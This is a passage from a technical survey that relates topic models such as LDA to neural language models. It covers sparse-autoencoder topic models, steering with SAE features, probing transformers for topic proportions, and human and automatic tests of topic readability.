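LDA has one θ for each document, whereas an SAE on a language model has a separate list of activations for every token. Nothing requires those lists to resemble each other within a document, and a feature might be active on a single comma. Girrbach and Akata avoid this mismatch by training their SAEs on document embeddings, with one vector per text, so their model applies less directly to the SAEs that researchers use to study language models.

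A topic model usually has far fewer topics than words, so if the topics are linearly independent, a document's expected word frequencies determine θ. By contrast, the embeddings in the paper have 768 dimensions and the SAEs have four times as many features, so many different lists of activations produce exactly the same embedding, and only the preference for sparsity selects one. SAEs on language models often have tens of thousands of features or more.

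Using squared error amounts to assuming Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. Hofmann objected to LSA because this assumption suits measurements better than word counts. The objection is weaker here because embeddings are not counts, but an SAE's errors need not be random noise either. Girrbach and Akata also trained a larger SAE on 480 million passages from Wikipedia and web pages. With 49,152 features, 32 of them active per passage, it explained 78.5% of the variance. The remaining fifth is noise under the model, although some of it may be content that the features missed.

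In the continuous topic model, a feature is a direction, and the SAE does not assign it probabilities for words such as *goal* or *vote*.

### Giving the features words

The paper's practical method, SAE-TM, adds the missing word distributions after training. It divides each document's activations by their total to get θ, keeps θ fixed, and fits a word distribution B_k for every feature with the formula

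p(w|d) = 0.3 p₀(w) + 0.7 Σ_k θ_k B_kw.

Here p₀ is a background distribution that accounts for common words, and the fitting gives more weight to words that occur in few documents. Apart from these additions, this is PLSI with the topic proportions supplied in advance. Fixing the proportions makes the fitting easier, because the log-likelihood is then concave in the word distributions and any local maximum is global. But the readable word lists then come from a mixture decoder fitted afterwards, not from the SAE's own decoder. Such a decoder can be fitted to any non-negative description of the documents, so readable lists are evidence that the features track vocabulary, but not that the SAE's decoder works like LDA's.

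Thousands of topics are too many to read, so SAE-TM merges them. It represents each feature by the average embedding of its most probable words and groups similar features by k-means clustering. It then averages the word distributions in each group, giving more weight to features that are more active overall, so each merged topic is still a probability distribution over words. Changing the number of topics requires only a new clustering.

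Girrbach and Akata tested SAE-TM on newsgroup posts, film reviews, restaurant reviews, news stories and tweets, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. A language model, Phi-4, had to find an intruder among five of a topic's top words, where guessing would be right 17% of the time. It also rated how well the top 20 words belonged together on a scale from 0 to 100. Girrbach and Akata measured diversity as the average distance between the word embeddings of different topics. The table compares SAE-TM with four of its eight competitors. AVITM and the embedded topic model appeared earlier, CombinedTM also uses document embeddings, and TSCTM is a model for short texts.

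| Model | Intruder found, 50 topics | Intruder found, 500 topics | Rating, 50 topics | Rating, 500 topics | Diversity, 50 topics | Diversity, 500 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-TM | 54% | 40% | 77 | 71 | 3.67 | 3.57 |
| TSCTM | 45% | 22% | 70 | 18 | 3.87 | 3.70 |
| CombinedTM | 41% | 32% | 70 | 51 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| AVITM | 39% | 31% | 69 | 60 | 3.36 | 3.13 |
| Embedded topic model | 22% | 19% | 28 | 16 | 3.08 | 3.34 |

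SAE-TM has the most coherent topics on average and is second in diversity. It leads in coherence partly because the tweets lower CombinedTM's average. CombinedTM scored at or barely above chance on them at every number of topics, but on the newsgroup posts it beat SAE-TM on intruder detection with 200 topics or more. SAE-TM's diversity rank depends on the measure, and it falls to fourth with 50 topics and fifth with 500 when diversity is measured as the share of top words that are unique. The comparison does not include LDA fitted by Gibbs sampling, which had more coherent topics than LDA fitted with AVITM in Srivastava and Sutton's experiments.

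A separate test measured whether the topics suit the documents. Phi-4 was given a document with one active and one inactive topic from the topic model, and judged whether each was relevant. It agreed with SAE-TM 67% of the time and with AVITM, the best competitor, 62% of the time. But it judged only 38% of SAE-TM's active topics to be relevant, compared with 29% for AVITM. This is weak support for reading normalised activations as the proportions of a document's subjects. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that activation strength does not always match a topic's importance, and that embeddings also encode sentiment, length and style.

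The same method works on images, with captions supplying the words. SAE-TM again had the highest coherence on three image collections, though with 50 topics its lead over CombinedTM in intruder detection was only 0.3 percentage points. In an analysis of 177,897 Japanese woodblock prints, domestic scenes were most common between 1780 and 1804 and became steadily rarer afterwards, while landscapes and buildings were more common in the twentieth century.

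### Themes or steerable directions

Girrbach and Akata also conclude from their model that features are themes, not directions for controlling a network. The usual way to attempt such control is steering, which adds a feature's direction to a language model's activations as it generates text, to produce a particular subject or style. They argue that changing a feature alone may not have a clean effect if it is only one of many components that together explain an embedding.

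Their model doesn't establish this, because it describes how embeddings are distributed and doesn't cover what the later layers of a network do with an altered vector. The evidence has to come from steering experiments. *AxBench* (2025) compared ways of making a language model include a given concept in its answers, and found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that poor labels explain much of this failure. They labelled features of an SAE on Gemma 2 9B by checking which ones were active in Stack Exchange posts with a given tag, such as *baseball*. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better. When they used 100 random features with their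 usual automatic labels, the results were about as poor as in AxBench. So some single features can steer a model well, but a feature picked at random with its published label probably won't.

A label can also correctly describe where a feature is active but mislead about what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B whose most active passages were disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature to a moderate strength made the model write like a contemplative philosopher, and doubling that strength eliminated the disclaimers instead of making them more frequent. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, and a search through the model's 50 top-ranked features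 found no other coherent switch of this kind. On Gemma 2 2B, suppressing a similar feature cleanly replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we".

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that suppressing any one of three Qwen features left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three filled 7 of 72 texts with placeholders. Changing the activations by the same amount in random directions did so in only 6 of 2,400. This supports the view that features act in combination, but it also shows that the combination affects what the model writes.

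### Topics made of features

The most direct evidence that themes can steer comes from Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*. Girrbach and Akata treat each SAE feature as a small topic. Zheng and colleagues treat features as the words, and fit an ordinary topic model on top of them:

1. Run each document through the language model Gemma 2 9B and apply an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 10.
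2. For each feature, count the tokens on which its activation is above the 80th percentile of its usual non-zero values.
3. Remove features for grammar, formatting, programming and similar matters, along with very frequent ones. About 8,750 remain.
4. Fit LDA to the counts. Each topic is now a probability distribution over features.
5. Describe each topic by the automatic labels of its most probable features, or by a one-sentence summary of those labels.

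They call the result mechanistic LDA, and they adapted the embedded topic model and the clustering method BERTopic in the same way. Counting solves the problem of having separate activations for every token, and the topic model is a genuine mixture with a Dirichlet prior. LDA's assumption that the counts are independent draws fits less well, because several features can be active on the same token, so the model probably overestimates the evidence about θ. The models also do poorly without the filtering in step 3.

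Zheng and colleagues compared their three models with the word-based versions and two other neural topic models on eight datasets. A language model, GPT-4.1, read a document and chose which of two models' topics described it better, 100 times for each pair of models. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, a scale from chess with an average here of 1500, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. For LDA and its mechanistic version the ratings were:

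| Dataset | LDA, top words | Mechanistic LDA, top features | LDA, summaries | Mechanistic LDA, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 1580 | 1613 | 1514 | 1614 |
| Congressional bills | 1763 | 1571 | 1578 | 1638 |
| Wikipedia articles | 1575 | 1641 | 1551 | 1628 |
| Yelp reviews | 1644 | 1715 | 1627 | 1621 |
| News articles | 1552 | 1576 | 1489 | 1590 |
| Emotional Reddit comments | 1442 | 1728 | 1452 | 1630 |
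| Poems | 1573 | 1662 | 1522 | 1536 |
| Short stories | 1545 | 1813 | 1439 | 1674 |

Among all the models, a mechanistic one was rated highest in 14 of 16 comparisons, and the mechanistic version beat its word-based counterpart in 42 of 48. The gains were largest on the Reddit comments, poems and stories, where tone and feeling matter but word counts capture them poorly. On the bills, precise keywords did better than feature labels.

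Some of the advantage comes from the form of the descriptions, because a phrase such as the feature label "expressions of disbelief or surprise" can explain more than a single word. Sixty-eight people repeated the comparison for the Wikipedia articles and the poems, and their ratings agreed well with GPT-4.1's, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.95. They preferred mechanistic LDA's feature labels to LDA's word lists by about 130 points on Wikipedia and 90 on the poems. When they saw summaries of both, both models scored 1574 on Wikipedia, and they scored 1546 and 1550 on the poems.

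The two kinds of LDA find different topics in some collections. On the Reddit comments and the poems, almost none of the mechanistic topics had proportions across documents that correlated at 0.5 or higher with those of any LDA topic. On the bills and the Wikipedia articles, more than 70% did.

To steer with a topic, Zheng and colleagues add up the directions of all its features, weighted by the topic's probabilities, and scale the sum to length one. They remove the part of the model's activations that already points in this direction, then add the vector at a chosen strength. When they steered with an immigration topic from the bills, the model continued the prompt "A text about" with a passage on people permitted to enter the United States as temporary residents.

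Zheng and colleagues tested steering systematically by generating equal numbers of steered and unsteered texts for each topic and having a language model pick the text that best matched the topic's summary. It picked a steered text 84% to 99% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% expected by chance. The steered texts used five strengths, and the three highest accounted for 80% of the choices. Those strengths also made the texts less fluent. Perplexity under the unsteered model was about 6.2 without steering and 6.3 to 6.5 at the lowest strength of 10, but 7.5 to 8.9 at 30 and 11 to 20 at 50. They describe the perplexities as close to the baseline, which is true only at the weaker strengths.

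These results contradict the broad claim that themes cannot steer a model, but they are compatible with the narrower claim that single features are poor controls, because Zheng and colleagues steered with sums of many features. They also tried vectors made from only the top one, five or ten features of a topic, and measured how much each vector raised the probability of documents about that topic relative to other documents. The vector with all the features had the largest effect.

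## Looking for topics inside transformers

Zheng and colleagues fitted topics to a language model's features, but nobody knows the correct topics for a collection of poems or short stories, so they could only compare their topics with those of other models. A topic model can also provide known topics to test against. Researchers can generate text from LDA, train a network on it, and look for the original topics inside the network. They can also fit LDA to real text and check whether a pretrained network's internal vectors contain the same topic proportions.

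Transformers are the networks behind GPT, Llama and nearly all other current language models. A transformer starts with a vector for each word, called an embedding. Its attention layers then update the vector at each position with a weighted average of information from other positions. The attention weights depend on the words at both positions, and a "value matrix" determines what each word contributes to the average.

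### Training on text from LDA

In *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, Li, Li and Risteski (2023) generated documents of 100 to 150 words from ten topics. Each topic had ten equally likely words of its own. The topic proportions came from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1, so most documents contained two to four topics. They then trained a one-layer transformer to predict the original words at a randomly selected 15% of positions, after replacing most of those words with a marker.

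Because the topics share no words, the ideal method is to estimate each topic's share from the visible words and divide that share equally among the topic's ten words. If 60% of the visible words belong to topic 1, each word of topic 1 should get a probability of about 0.06. A matrix can do this if each visible word adds the same amount to the scores of all ten words in its topic and nothing to the scores of other words. This 100-by-100 word matrix has ten square blocks along its diagonal.

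The trained networks showed this pattern. When Li and colleagues gave each word a fixed coordinate of its own and kept attention uniform, the value matrix developed the ten blocks. When they trained all the parts together, blocks appeared in the inner products of the embeddings, though sometimes only the diagonal stood out. Attention was also higher, on average, between words of the same topic. Training only the embeddings or only the value matrix gave nearly as low a loss as training everything, so either part can encode the topics, and inspecting only one could miss topics in the other.

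Li and colleagues also proved that these patterns are optimal, but under strong assumptions. Their theorems use squared error, infinitely long documents, equally common topics within each document, and topics with no words in common. They also freeze parts of the network. For the embeddings, they fix the value matrix, and for the value matrix, they fix the embeddings, with uniform attention in both cases. For attention, they freeze the value matrix at its optimum, let the number of topics go to infinity, and allow only three levels of attention: to the same word, to another word of the same topic, and to a word of a different topic. For ten topics with four in each document, the resulting formula gives only a loose range for the best attention within a topic, from 1.7 to about 59,000 times the attention between topics.

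The theorem about the value matrix is more precise. With the experiment's settings, it gives an entry of 0.108 for two words of the same topic and −0.008 for two words of different topics. The small negative value only offsets a constant that the marker for hidden words adds to every score. So the structure is additive and essentially non-negative, like LDA's decoder. But this depends on training with squared error, which lets the network output probabilities directly. Networks trained with the usual loss also developed blocks, but they combine scores like a product-of-experts decoder.

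In models trained on real text, the pattern is often weaker. Li and colleagues fitted LDA with 100 topics to Wikipedia articles, kept the most probable words of each topic, and assigned each word to only one topic. In BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, the embeddings of two words from the same topic were 1.11 to 1.21 times as similar as those of words from different topics, and attention between them was 1.22 to 1.32 times as high. In Electra, another model, the ratios were up to 7.7 for similarity and 2.1 for attention. In a BERT with random weights, they were almost exactly 1. The similarity ratios are hard to compare across models, since a ratio can be large just because the average similarity between words from different topics is close to zero. The ratios are evidence that words from the same LDA topic tend to have similar embeddings, but they don't show that the network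 computes a document's topic proportions.

### Stored topics or running counts

A network can also predict text from a topic model fairly well without storing any topics. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, worked out when this happens. Their documents have one topic each, so the data come from a mixture of unigrams and not from LDA. There are two good ways to predict the next word. The specialised method stores the K topics, uses the words so far to compute the posterior probability of each topic, and averages the topics with these probabilities as weights. The in-context method stores no topics and only counts words:

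p(next word is w) = (n_w + 1) / (t + V),

where n_w is the number of times w has occurred in the first t words. This is the best possible rule for a new topic if all word distributions are equally likely in advance.

Suppose a document begins "goal goal vote", and the stored topics are the sport topic A and the politics topic B from the four-word example. The two methods then give these probabilities for the next word:

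| Next word | Stored topics | Running counts |
|---|---|---|
| goal | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| match | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| vote | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| party | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Both favour *goal*. But only the method with stored topics gives a high probability to *match*, which has not occurred yet.

Cagnetta and Christensen trained small transformers on such data and tested them on documents from the training topics and from new ones. With 64 words and 32 topics, the network matched the specialised method on the training topics but did worse on new topics than giving every word the same probability. With 8,192 topics, it followed the counting rule on both.

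The outcome depends on the amount of data as well as the number of topics. A network can learn the specialised method once the training text has more words than the topics have parameters, which is about KV. The counting rule has at most V² parameters however many topics there are, so with many topics a network can learn it first. In one experiment with a vocabulary of 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words, KV was 16,384 words, or 128 documents. As the number of training documents grew, the loss at first fell for both the training topics and new ones. With still more documents, it kept falling for the training topics but rose for new ones. The theory predicted the scale of both changes without any fitted constants.

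Low loss on text from a topic model therefore does not prove that a network has learned the topics. Testing the network on documents from new topics helps to distinguish the two methods. Even a network that has stored the topics need not compute topic proportions in LDA's sense. The weights in the specialised method are a posterior over single topics, as in any mixture of unigrams, so they concentrate on one topic as the document gets longer. Cagnetta and Christensen do not analyse documents that mix several topics.

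### Probing for topic proportions

For a document x₁, x₂, … in which word order doesn't matter, de Finetti's theorem leads to

p(x_{n+1}|x₁, …, x_n) = ∫ p(x_{n+1}|θ) p(θ|x₁, …, x_n) dθ.

The best prediction of the next word thus depends on the earlier words only through what they reveal about θ. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a network trained to predict the next word should therefore contain information about θ in its internal vectors. Word order matters in real text, but less for topics than for grammar, so they expected to find topic proportions in ordinary language models too.

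They tested this with a linear probe, which multiplies a document's internal vector by a matrix and applies softmax to get K topic proportions. They trained the probe to reproduce θ and left the network unchanged. They scored it by how often the topic with the largest predicted proportion was also the largest in θ.

In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 documents of 100 words from five topics and trained small networks on them. With α = 0.5, the probe found the largest topic 83% of the time in a transformer that predicts the next word and 84% in a small BERT, compared with 87% for LDA. With α = 1, which mixes the topics more evenly, the results were 71% for the next-word model, 47% for BERT and 80% for LDA.

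These figures may not show that the networks learned about topics, because a probe might succeed if a network merely gave each word a distinctive vector. Zhang and colleagues trained a simpler model, a table of word vectors together with a probe, directly on the topic proportions, and its accuracy was 86% with α = 0.5 and 79% with α = 1. To check whether the networks had learned more than this, they made five datasets, each from a different set of topics, trained a network on each, and probed every network for the topics of every dataset. The next-word transformers did well only on their own dataset, which suggests that training on particular topics had shaped their vectors. The difference was smaller for BERT.

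For real text, they fitted LDA to the 20 Newsgroups posts and to WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used its estimates of θ as the target. The probes found the largest topic this often:

| Network | Newsgroups, 20 topics | Newsgroups, 100 topics | Wikipedia, 20 topics | Wikipedia, 100 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61% | 42% | 87% | 74% |
| GPT-2 Large | 62% | 43% | 89% | 74% |
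| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 63% | 43% | 87% | 70% |
| BERT | 56% | 39% | 85% | 72% |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 27% | 14% | 58% | 33% |

Random guessing among 20 topics would be right 5% of the time, but the untrained GPT-2 is a better baseline because its vectors still depend on the words in the document. On Wikipedia, probes on it reach 58% accuracy, so training adds about 29 percentage points. Llama 2 has 56 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 but does no better overall, possibly because errors in LDA's estimates limit the scores. Probes on the newsgroup posts were more accurate at positions where the network predicted words better, even after Zhang and colleagues controlled for position and for how predictable the whole document was.

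Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the LDA model they used as the target is unlikely to match the network's analysis of topics. Non-identifiability makes this worse. In the four-word example, a document's share of the blended topic A′ is a linear function of its share of topic A, so if a linear map without softmax can recover one share, another such map can recover the other equally well. A successful probe therefore can't show which set of topics the network has, or whether it has separate topics at all.

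In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) generalised the argument. A network that predicts perfectly needs a "predictive sufficient statistic", a summary of the earlier words that contains everything relevant to the next one. They tested this on data from a hidden Markov model, in which each word depends on a hidden state that changes from word to word. A probe for the probabilities of the next state found the most likely one 91% of the time. Accuracy was only 60% when the target was the state in the single best sequence of states, which the network doesn't need for prediction. In a separate test on sequences of numbers, the vector at the tenth position encoded the tenth number almost perfectly but not the previous nine, so the network had not simply memorised its input.

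The argument concerns what information a vector contains, not how the vector encodes it. For text from LDA, a document's word counts are also a sufficient statistic, so a network could in principle keep a compressed version of the counts and never compute θ.

### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

Information can be present in a network's vectors without affecting its predictions. The probe is a separate model, and the later layers of the network may not use the direction the probe relies on. In some of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the probe's input was the average of the vectors at all positions, because this gave the best results, but the network doesn't predict the next word from that average.

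The controls with random weights and with other datasets show that the probe isn't doing all the work, but they can't show that the network uses θ. This takes an intervention:

1. Choose a vector that the network does use, such as the one at the last position in a middle layer. Train a probe on it.
2. Find a small change to the vector that moves the probe's output from, say, 70% sport to 30% sport.
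3. Make the change, run the remaining layers and compare the predictions. If the network worked like the four-word example, the probability of *goal* would fall from 0.356 to 0.164, and that of *vote* would rise from 0.164 to 0.356. In a real language model, one would look for a shift from the words of one topic to those of the other.
4. Repeat the test with random changes of the same size.

If the predictions shift towards the new topic in step 3 but not in step 4, the network uses the direction or something closely tied to it. The main experiments in *Deep de Finetti* do not include this test. Zheng and colleagues' steering experiments come closer, but they took their topics from SAE features rather than from a probe for θ.

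In *LLM as Attention-Informed NTM and Topic Modeling as long-input Generation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 48 *New York Times* articles to the language model Qwen3-8B and asked it to write six topics. They recorded the attention from each topic's words to each article, averaged the largest weights, and assigned every article to the topic with the highest average. Another language model judged 26 of the 48 assignments correct. Twelve articles fitted none of the six topics, so the highest possible score was 36. Xu and colleagues also ranked words by attention to get a word list for each topic, but these weights range from 0 to 1 and need not sum to one, so they aren't word distributions. The study is weak evidence that the model relies on anything like topic proportions, because it used so few articles and didn't test the effect of changing the attention weights.

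### Signed directions in next-word prediction

The studies so far looked for structure that a topic model had defined in advance. Another approach is to derive from the training task itself what structure a network should learn. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) start from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context (the text before the next word). An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise. They subtract each column's average and apply the singular value decomposition. In their theory, the word vectors of a network trained for long enough point along the singular vectors of this table, up to a rotation.

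Suppose *goal* and *match* can follow one context, and *vote* and *party* can follow another. After subtracting each column's average, the columns are (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A single direction describes both, with sport at the positive end and politics at the negative end. A topic model would need two topics, each with non-negative probabilities. Subtracting the averages makes every column sum to zero, so each direction must have both positive and negative entries for words. LSA, which Zhao and Thrampoulidis cite as a forerunner, has the same signed structure.

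Like LSA, it is also hard to interpret. In a tiny dataset about plants and animals, the first direction separated *apple* and *tulip* from *dog* and *shark*, and the second separated mammals from other animals. But in tables built from children's stories and Wikipedia text, with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts, individual directions were not interpretable. Zhao and Thrampoulidis therefore grouped words by their signs on the first five to seven directions. Five directions allow 2⁵ = 32 sign combinations. Some of these groups were easy to name, such as past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers.

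The groups resemble a topic model's lists of top words, but each word belongs to only one group, whereas a topic model can give *party* a high probability in several topics. Most of the groups were based on grammar, probably because the contexts were only two to six words long. The same method applied to GPT-2's word vectors also found groups based on meaning. The evidence that the groups are readable consists of word clouds, with no test by independent judges.

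The theory assumes that vectors have at least as many coordinates as the vocabulary has words, but in real language models they have fewer. It also assumes that each context's vector can take any value, regardless of the words in the context. This second assumption matters most for long contexts, which usually occur only once in the training data and so have only one next word. Two such contexts with different next words have nothing in common in the table, however similar their meaning. The theory of neural collapse then predicts that a fully trained network will place contexts with different next words equally far apart.

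In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) tested this prediction on three artificial languages. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs contained a unique number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The network had to output one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels don't indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star. Zhao and colleagues compared the inner products of the network's vectors with two tables, one that counted the attributes each pair of inputs shared and one that recorded only whether the pair had the same label.

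Early in training, the vectors reflected the shared attributes, and in some networks the correlation was close to 1. Later this structure faded and the vectors came to depend mainly on the label. Both stages were clearer in larger networks. The other two languages, one with simple sentences and one with nested phrases, gave similar results, although narrow networks trained on nested phrases kept more of the early structure. These networks trained for up to 10,000 passes over the same data, while language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times. It therefore isn't clear how far language models get towards the second stage.

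At its peak, the early structure looks additive, as if each vector were the sum of a colour and a shape. But inner products don't change when all the vectors rotate together, so the comparison can't show whether the network represents colour and shape with non-negative coordinates, as a topic model would, or with signed ones.

### Fitting a topic model to a language model's predictions

One can also leave the network's internal structure aside and fit a topic model to its output. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* does this in three steps:

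1. Give a language model a document and ask for a single word that describes its theme.
2. Record the scores of the possible next words, keep those in a vocabulary of 2,000 words, and apply softmax after dividing the scores by 3, which spreads the probability over more words.
3. Train a topic model such as ProdLDA to reproduce this distribution instead of the document's word counts. The encoder's input is the language model's last internal vector.

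For a newsgroup post about a hockey trade, the target distribution can include *sports* and *hockey* even though neither word appears in the post. The experiments used newsgroup posts, tweets and programming questions from Stack Overflow, with language models of 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares ordinary ProdLDA with a version trained on the predictions of Llama 3.2 1B, with results averaged over topic counts from 25 to 100. Purity is the percentage of documents whose label is the most common one among documents with the same main topic. For each document, precision is the percentage of the five documents with the most similar topic proportions that share its label.

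| Collection | Purity, word counts | Purity, Llama's predictions | Precision, word counts | Precision, Llama's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 36% | 56% | 35% | 55% |
| Tweets | 53% | 78% | 77% | 90% |
| Stack Overflow | 27% | 70% | 24% | 75% |

Most of the improvement comes from the target, meaning what the topic model is trained to reproduce. When the model kept Llama's internal vectors as input but was trained to reproduce word counts, purity on Stack Overflow fell from 70% to 34%. When it kept Llama's predictions as the target but took its input vectors from a separate embedding model, purity fell to 47%. The method also made one topic model, FASTopic, worse on the tweets, where its precision dropped from 81% to about 62%.

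These topics describe how the language model answers one question. In a test with five wordings of the prompt, the wording affected coherence no more than the random seed did, but it affected purity and how much the topics differed from one another more than the seed did. θ also changes meaning, because it now summarises which labels the language model gives high probability. The documents' own labels are also subjects, which probably helps explain the large gain in purity.

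The paper interprets the language model's predictions as an average over hidden concepts, using the same kind of integral as the argument from de Finetti's theorem. The experiments do not test this interpretation, because ProdLDA forces the topic proportions to be non-negative for any target. A more direct test would fit a signed factorisation with the same number of dimensions to the same predictions and compare the two models' errors on new documents. If the topic model did as well despite its tighter constraints, that would be some evidence that non-negative topics suit the language model's output.

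## How to test whether topics and neural features can be read

Many judgements about readability so far rest on word lists that researchers printed and assessed themselves. This is weak evidence, because people can find a theme in almost any list once they expect one. In an intrusion test, a judge tries to find one wrong item hidden among several right ones. If the right items have nothing in common, the judge can only guess, so researchers can compare the score with chance.

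### Intruding words and topics

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced two intrusion tests for topic models. In the word test, people see a topic's five most probable words and an intruder, in random order, and try to pick out the intruder. The intruder has a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another, so people can't spot it just because it is a rare word. Nearly everyone picks *apple* out of *dog*, *cat*, *horse*, *apple*, *pig* and *cow*. With *car*, *teacher*, *platypus*, *agile*, *blue* and *Zaire*, people have to guess, with a one in six chance of being right.

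The topic test checks the topic proportions θ_d instead of the word distributions. People see the title and first few sentences of a document, along with four topics, each represented by its eight top words. Three of them have the highest proportions in the document, and the fourth is a random topic with a low proportion. The score for one answer is

log θ_intruder − log θ_chosen,

which is zero for a correct answer. If the intruder has a proportion of 0.001 and the reader rejects a topic with a proportion of 0.3, the score is −5.7. A Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored close to zero. The article "Book" scored badly because it touches on history, science and commerce, and people disagreed with the model about which topics belonged.

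Chang and colleagues fitted PLSI, LDA and the correlated topic model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using 50, 100 and 150 topics. The correlated topic model uses a logistic-normal distribution, which lets it represent topics that tend to occur together. Eight people were paid to answer each question. On average, people found the intruding word roughly 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. They were very good at finding it in a topic with *artist*, *exhibition*, *gallery*, *museum* and *painting*. In a topic with *committee*, *legislation*, *proposal*, *republican* and *taxis*, seven of the eight people chose *taxis*, which was one of the topic's own top words.

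The models that predicted text best did not have the most readable topics. The correlated topic model had the highest held-out likelihood in three of the six settings, more than either LDA or PLSI, but its topics generally did worst in both tests. Its advantage in prediction was small. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, the reported likelihoods correspond to perplexities of about 1,615 for the correlated topic model, 1,680 for LDA and 1,695 for PLSI.

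Chang and colleagues also report that scores on the word test tended to fall as likelihood rose. This trend is less certain, because each model's trend line on each corpus has only three points, one for each number of topics. The trend may arise only because models with more topics have narrower ones, which are harder to recognise. The correlated topic model may also have faced a harder test, since an intruder from a closely related topic is difficult to spot. The experiment is good evidence that likelihood isn't a reliable measure of readability, but not that improving one harms the other.

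### A coherence score and what it misses

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so most researchers use an automatic coherence score. The standard one is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words w and v it is

NPMI(w, v) = log[ p(w, v) / (p(w) p(v)) ] / ( −log p(w, v) ).

Here p(w) is the share of windows in a reference corpus that contain w, and p(w, v) is the share that contain both w and v. A window is a short stretch of text, usually ten words long. NPMI is 1 for words that occur only together, 0 for words that occur independently, and −1 for words that never occur together. The topic's score is the average over all pairs of its top words.

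Suppose a topic's top words are *goal*, *match* and *party*, and the reference corpus has 10,000 windows. *Goal* occurs in 200 of them, and *match* and *party* each occur in 400.

| Pair | Windows with both | Expected if independent | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal, match | 100 | 8 | 0.55 |
| match, party | 20 | 16 | 0.04 |
| goal, party | 5 | 8 | −0.06 |

For *goal* and *match*, the calculation is log(0.01 / 0.0008) / (−log 0.01) = 2.53 / 4.61 = 0.55. The topic's coherence is the average of the three values, 0.17.

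The score is biased towards rare words that consistently occur together. Two technical terms that occur only in the same ten windows have an NPMI of 1, even if few readers know either term.

This bias matters when comparing neural topic models with LDA. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), Hoyle, Goel and colleagues reviewed forty papers on neural topic models. All claimed better coherence than earlier models, but none had systematically tested its topics on people. They then compared LDA, fitted by Gibbs sampling, with the embedded topic model and the Dirichlet-VAE, a successor to ProdLDA. For each model, they tried 164 settings and kept the one with the highest NPMI. At least fifteen people judged each topic, either by rating on a three-point scale how well its words belonged together or by looking for an intruder word.

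On Wikipedia, the average NPMI of the top five words was 0.156 for LDA and 0.256 for the Dirichlet-VAE. People saw no such gap. The Dirichlet-VAE did better on the intrusion test, but LDA had higher ratings, and all the models averaged between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3. Some topics with the largest disagreements between people and NPMI were these:

| Some of the topic's words | Model | NPMI | Rating | Intruder found |
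|---|---|---|---|---|
| *inc*, *6mo*, *earns*, *otc* | Dirichlet-VAE | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| *bedroom*, *bath*, *taxes*, *broker* | LDA | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| *medicaid*, *medicare*, *hospitals*, *welfare* | Dirichlet-VAE | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| *city*, *mayor*, *state*, *governor* | LDA | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

People said they knew the words more than 90% of the time for LDA and the embedded topic model, but only 70% of the time for the Dirichlet-VAE. The topic with *bedroom* and *taxes* also shows a weakness of the human tests. Its words come from property listings, which are easy to recognise in the newspaper but not from a list of words.

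NPMI gives some information about the quality of individual topics. With large reference corpora, its rank correlation with human scores was between 0.27 and 0.48. It is less reliable for deciding which of two models is better. Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as rival models. Even with the best automatic scores, about a fifth of the significant differences between sets did not appear in the human judgements. ProdLDA's lead over LDA in coherence is based on the same kind of score, so it needs the same caution.

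### Judgements by people and language models

*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) later tested topics the way social scientists use them. Each participant read seven documents and fifteen keywords from one topic and wrote a label for it. Participants then scored seven new documents from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted the label, and ranked them. A good topic model should give the highest proportions of the topic to the documents that people rank highest.

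On Wikipedia articles, LDA matched people's judgments best, ahead of both the clustering method BERTopic and a neural topic model that uses document embeddings. For several BERTopic topics, the correlation with people's judgments was negative. NPMI did not predict which topics people would find good, with correlations between −0.18 and 0.01. The comparison is fairly small, with eight topics from each model on each collection, but the procedure seems sound. People agreed closely on which documents belonged in groups built from Wikipedia's own categories, so poor agreement on a model's topic probably reflects the topic and not the task.

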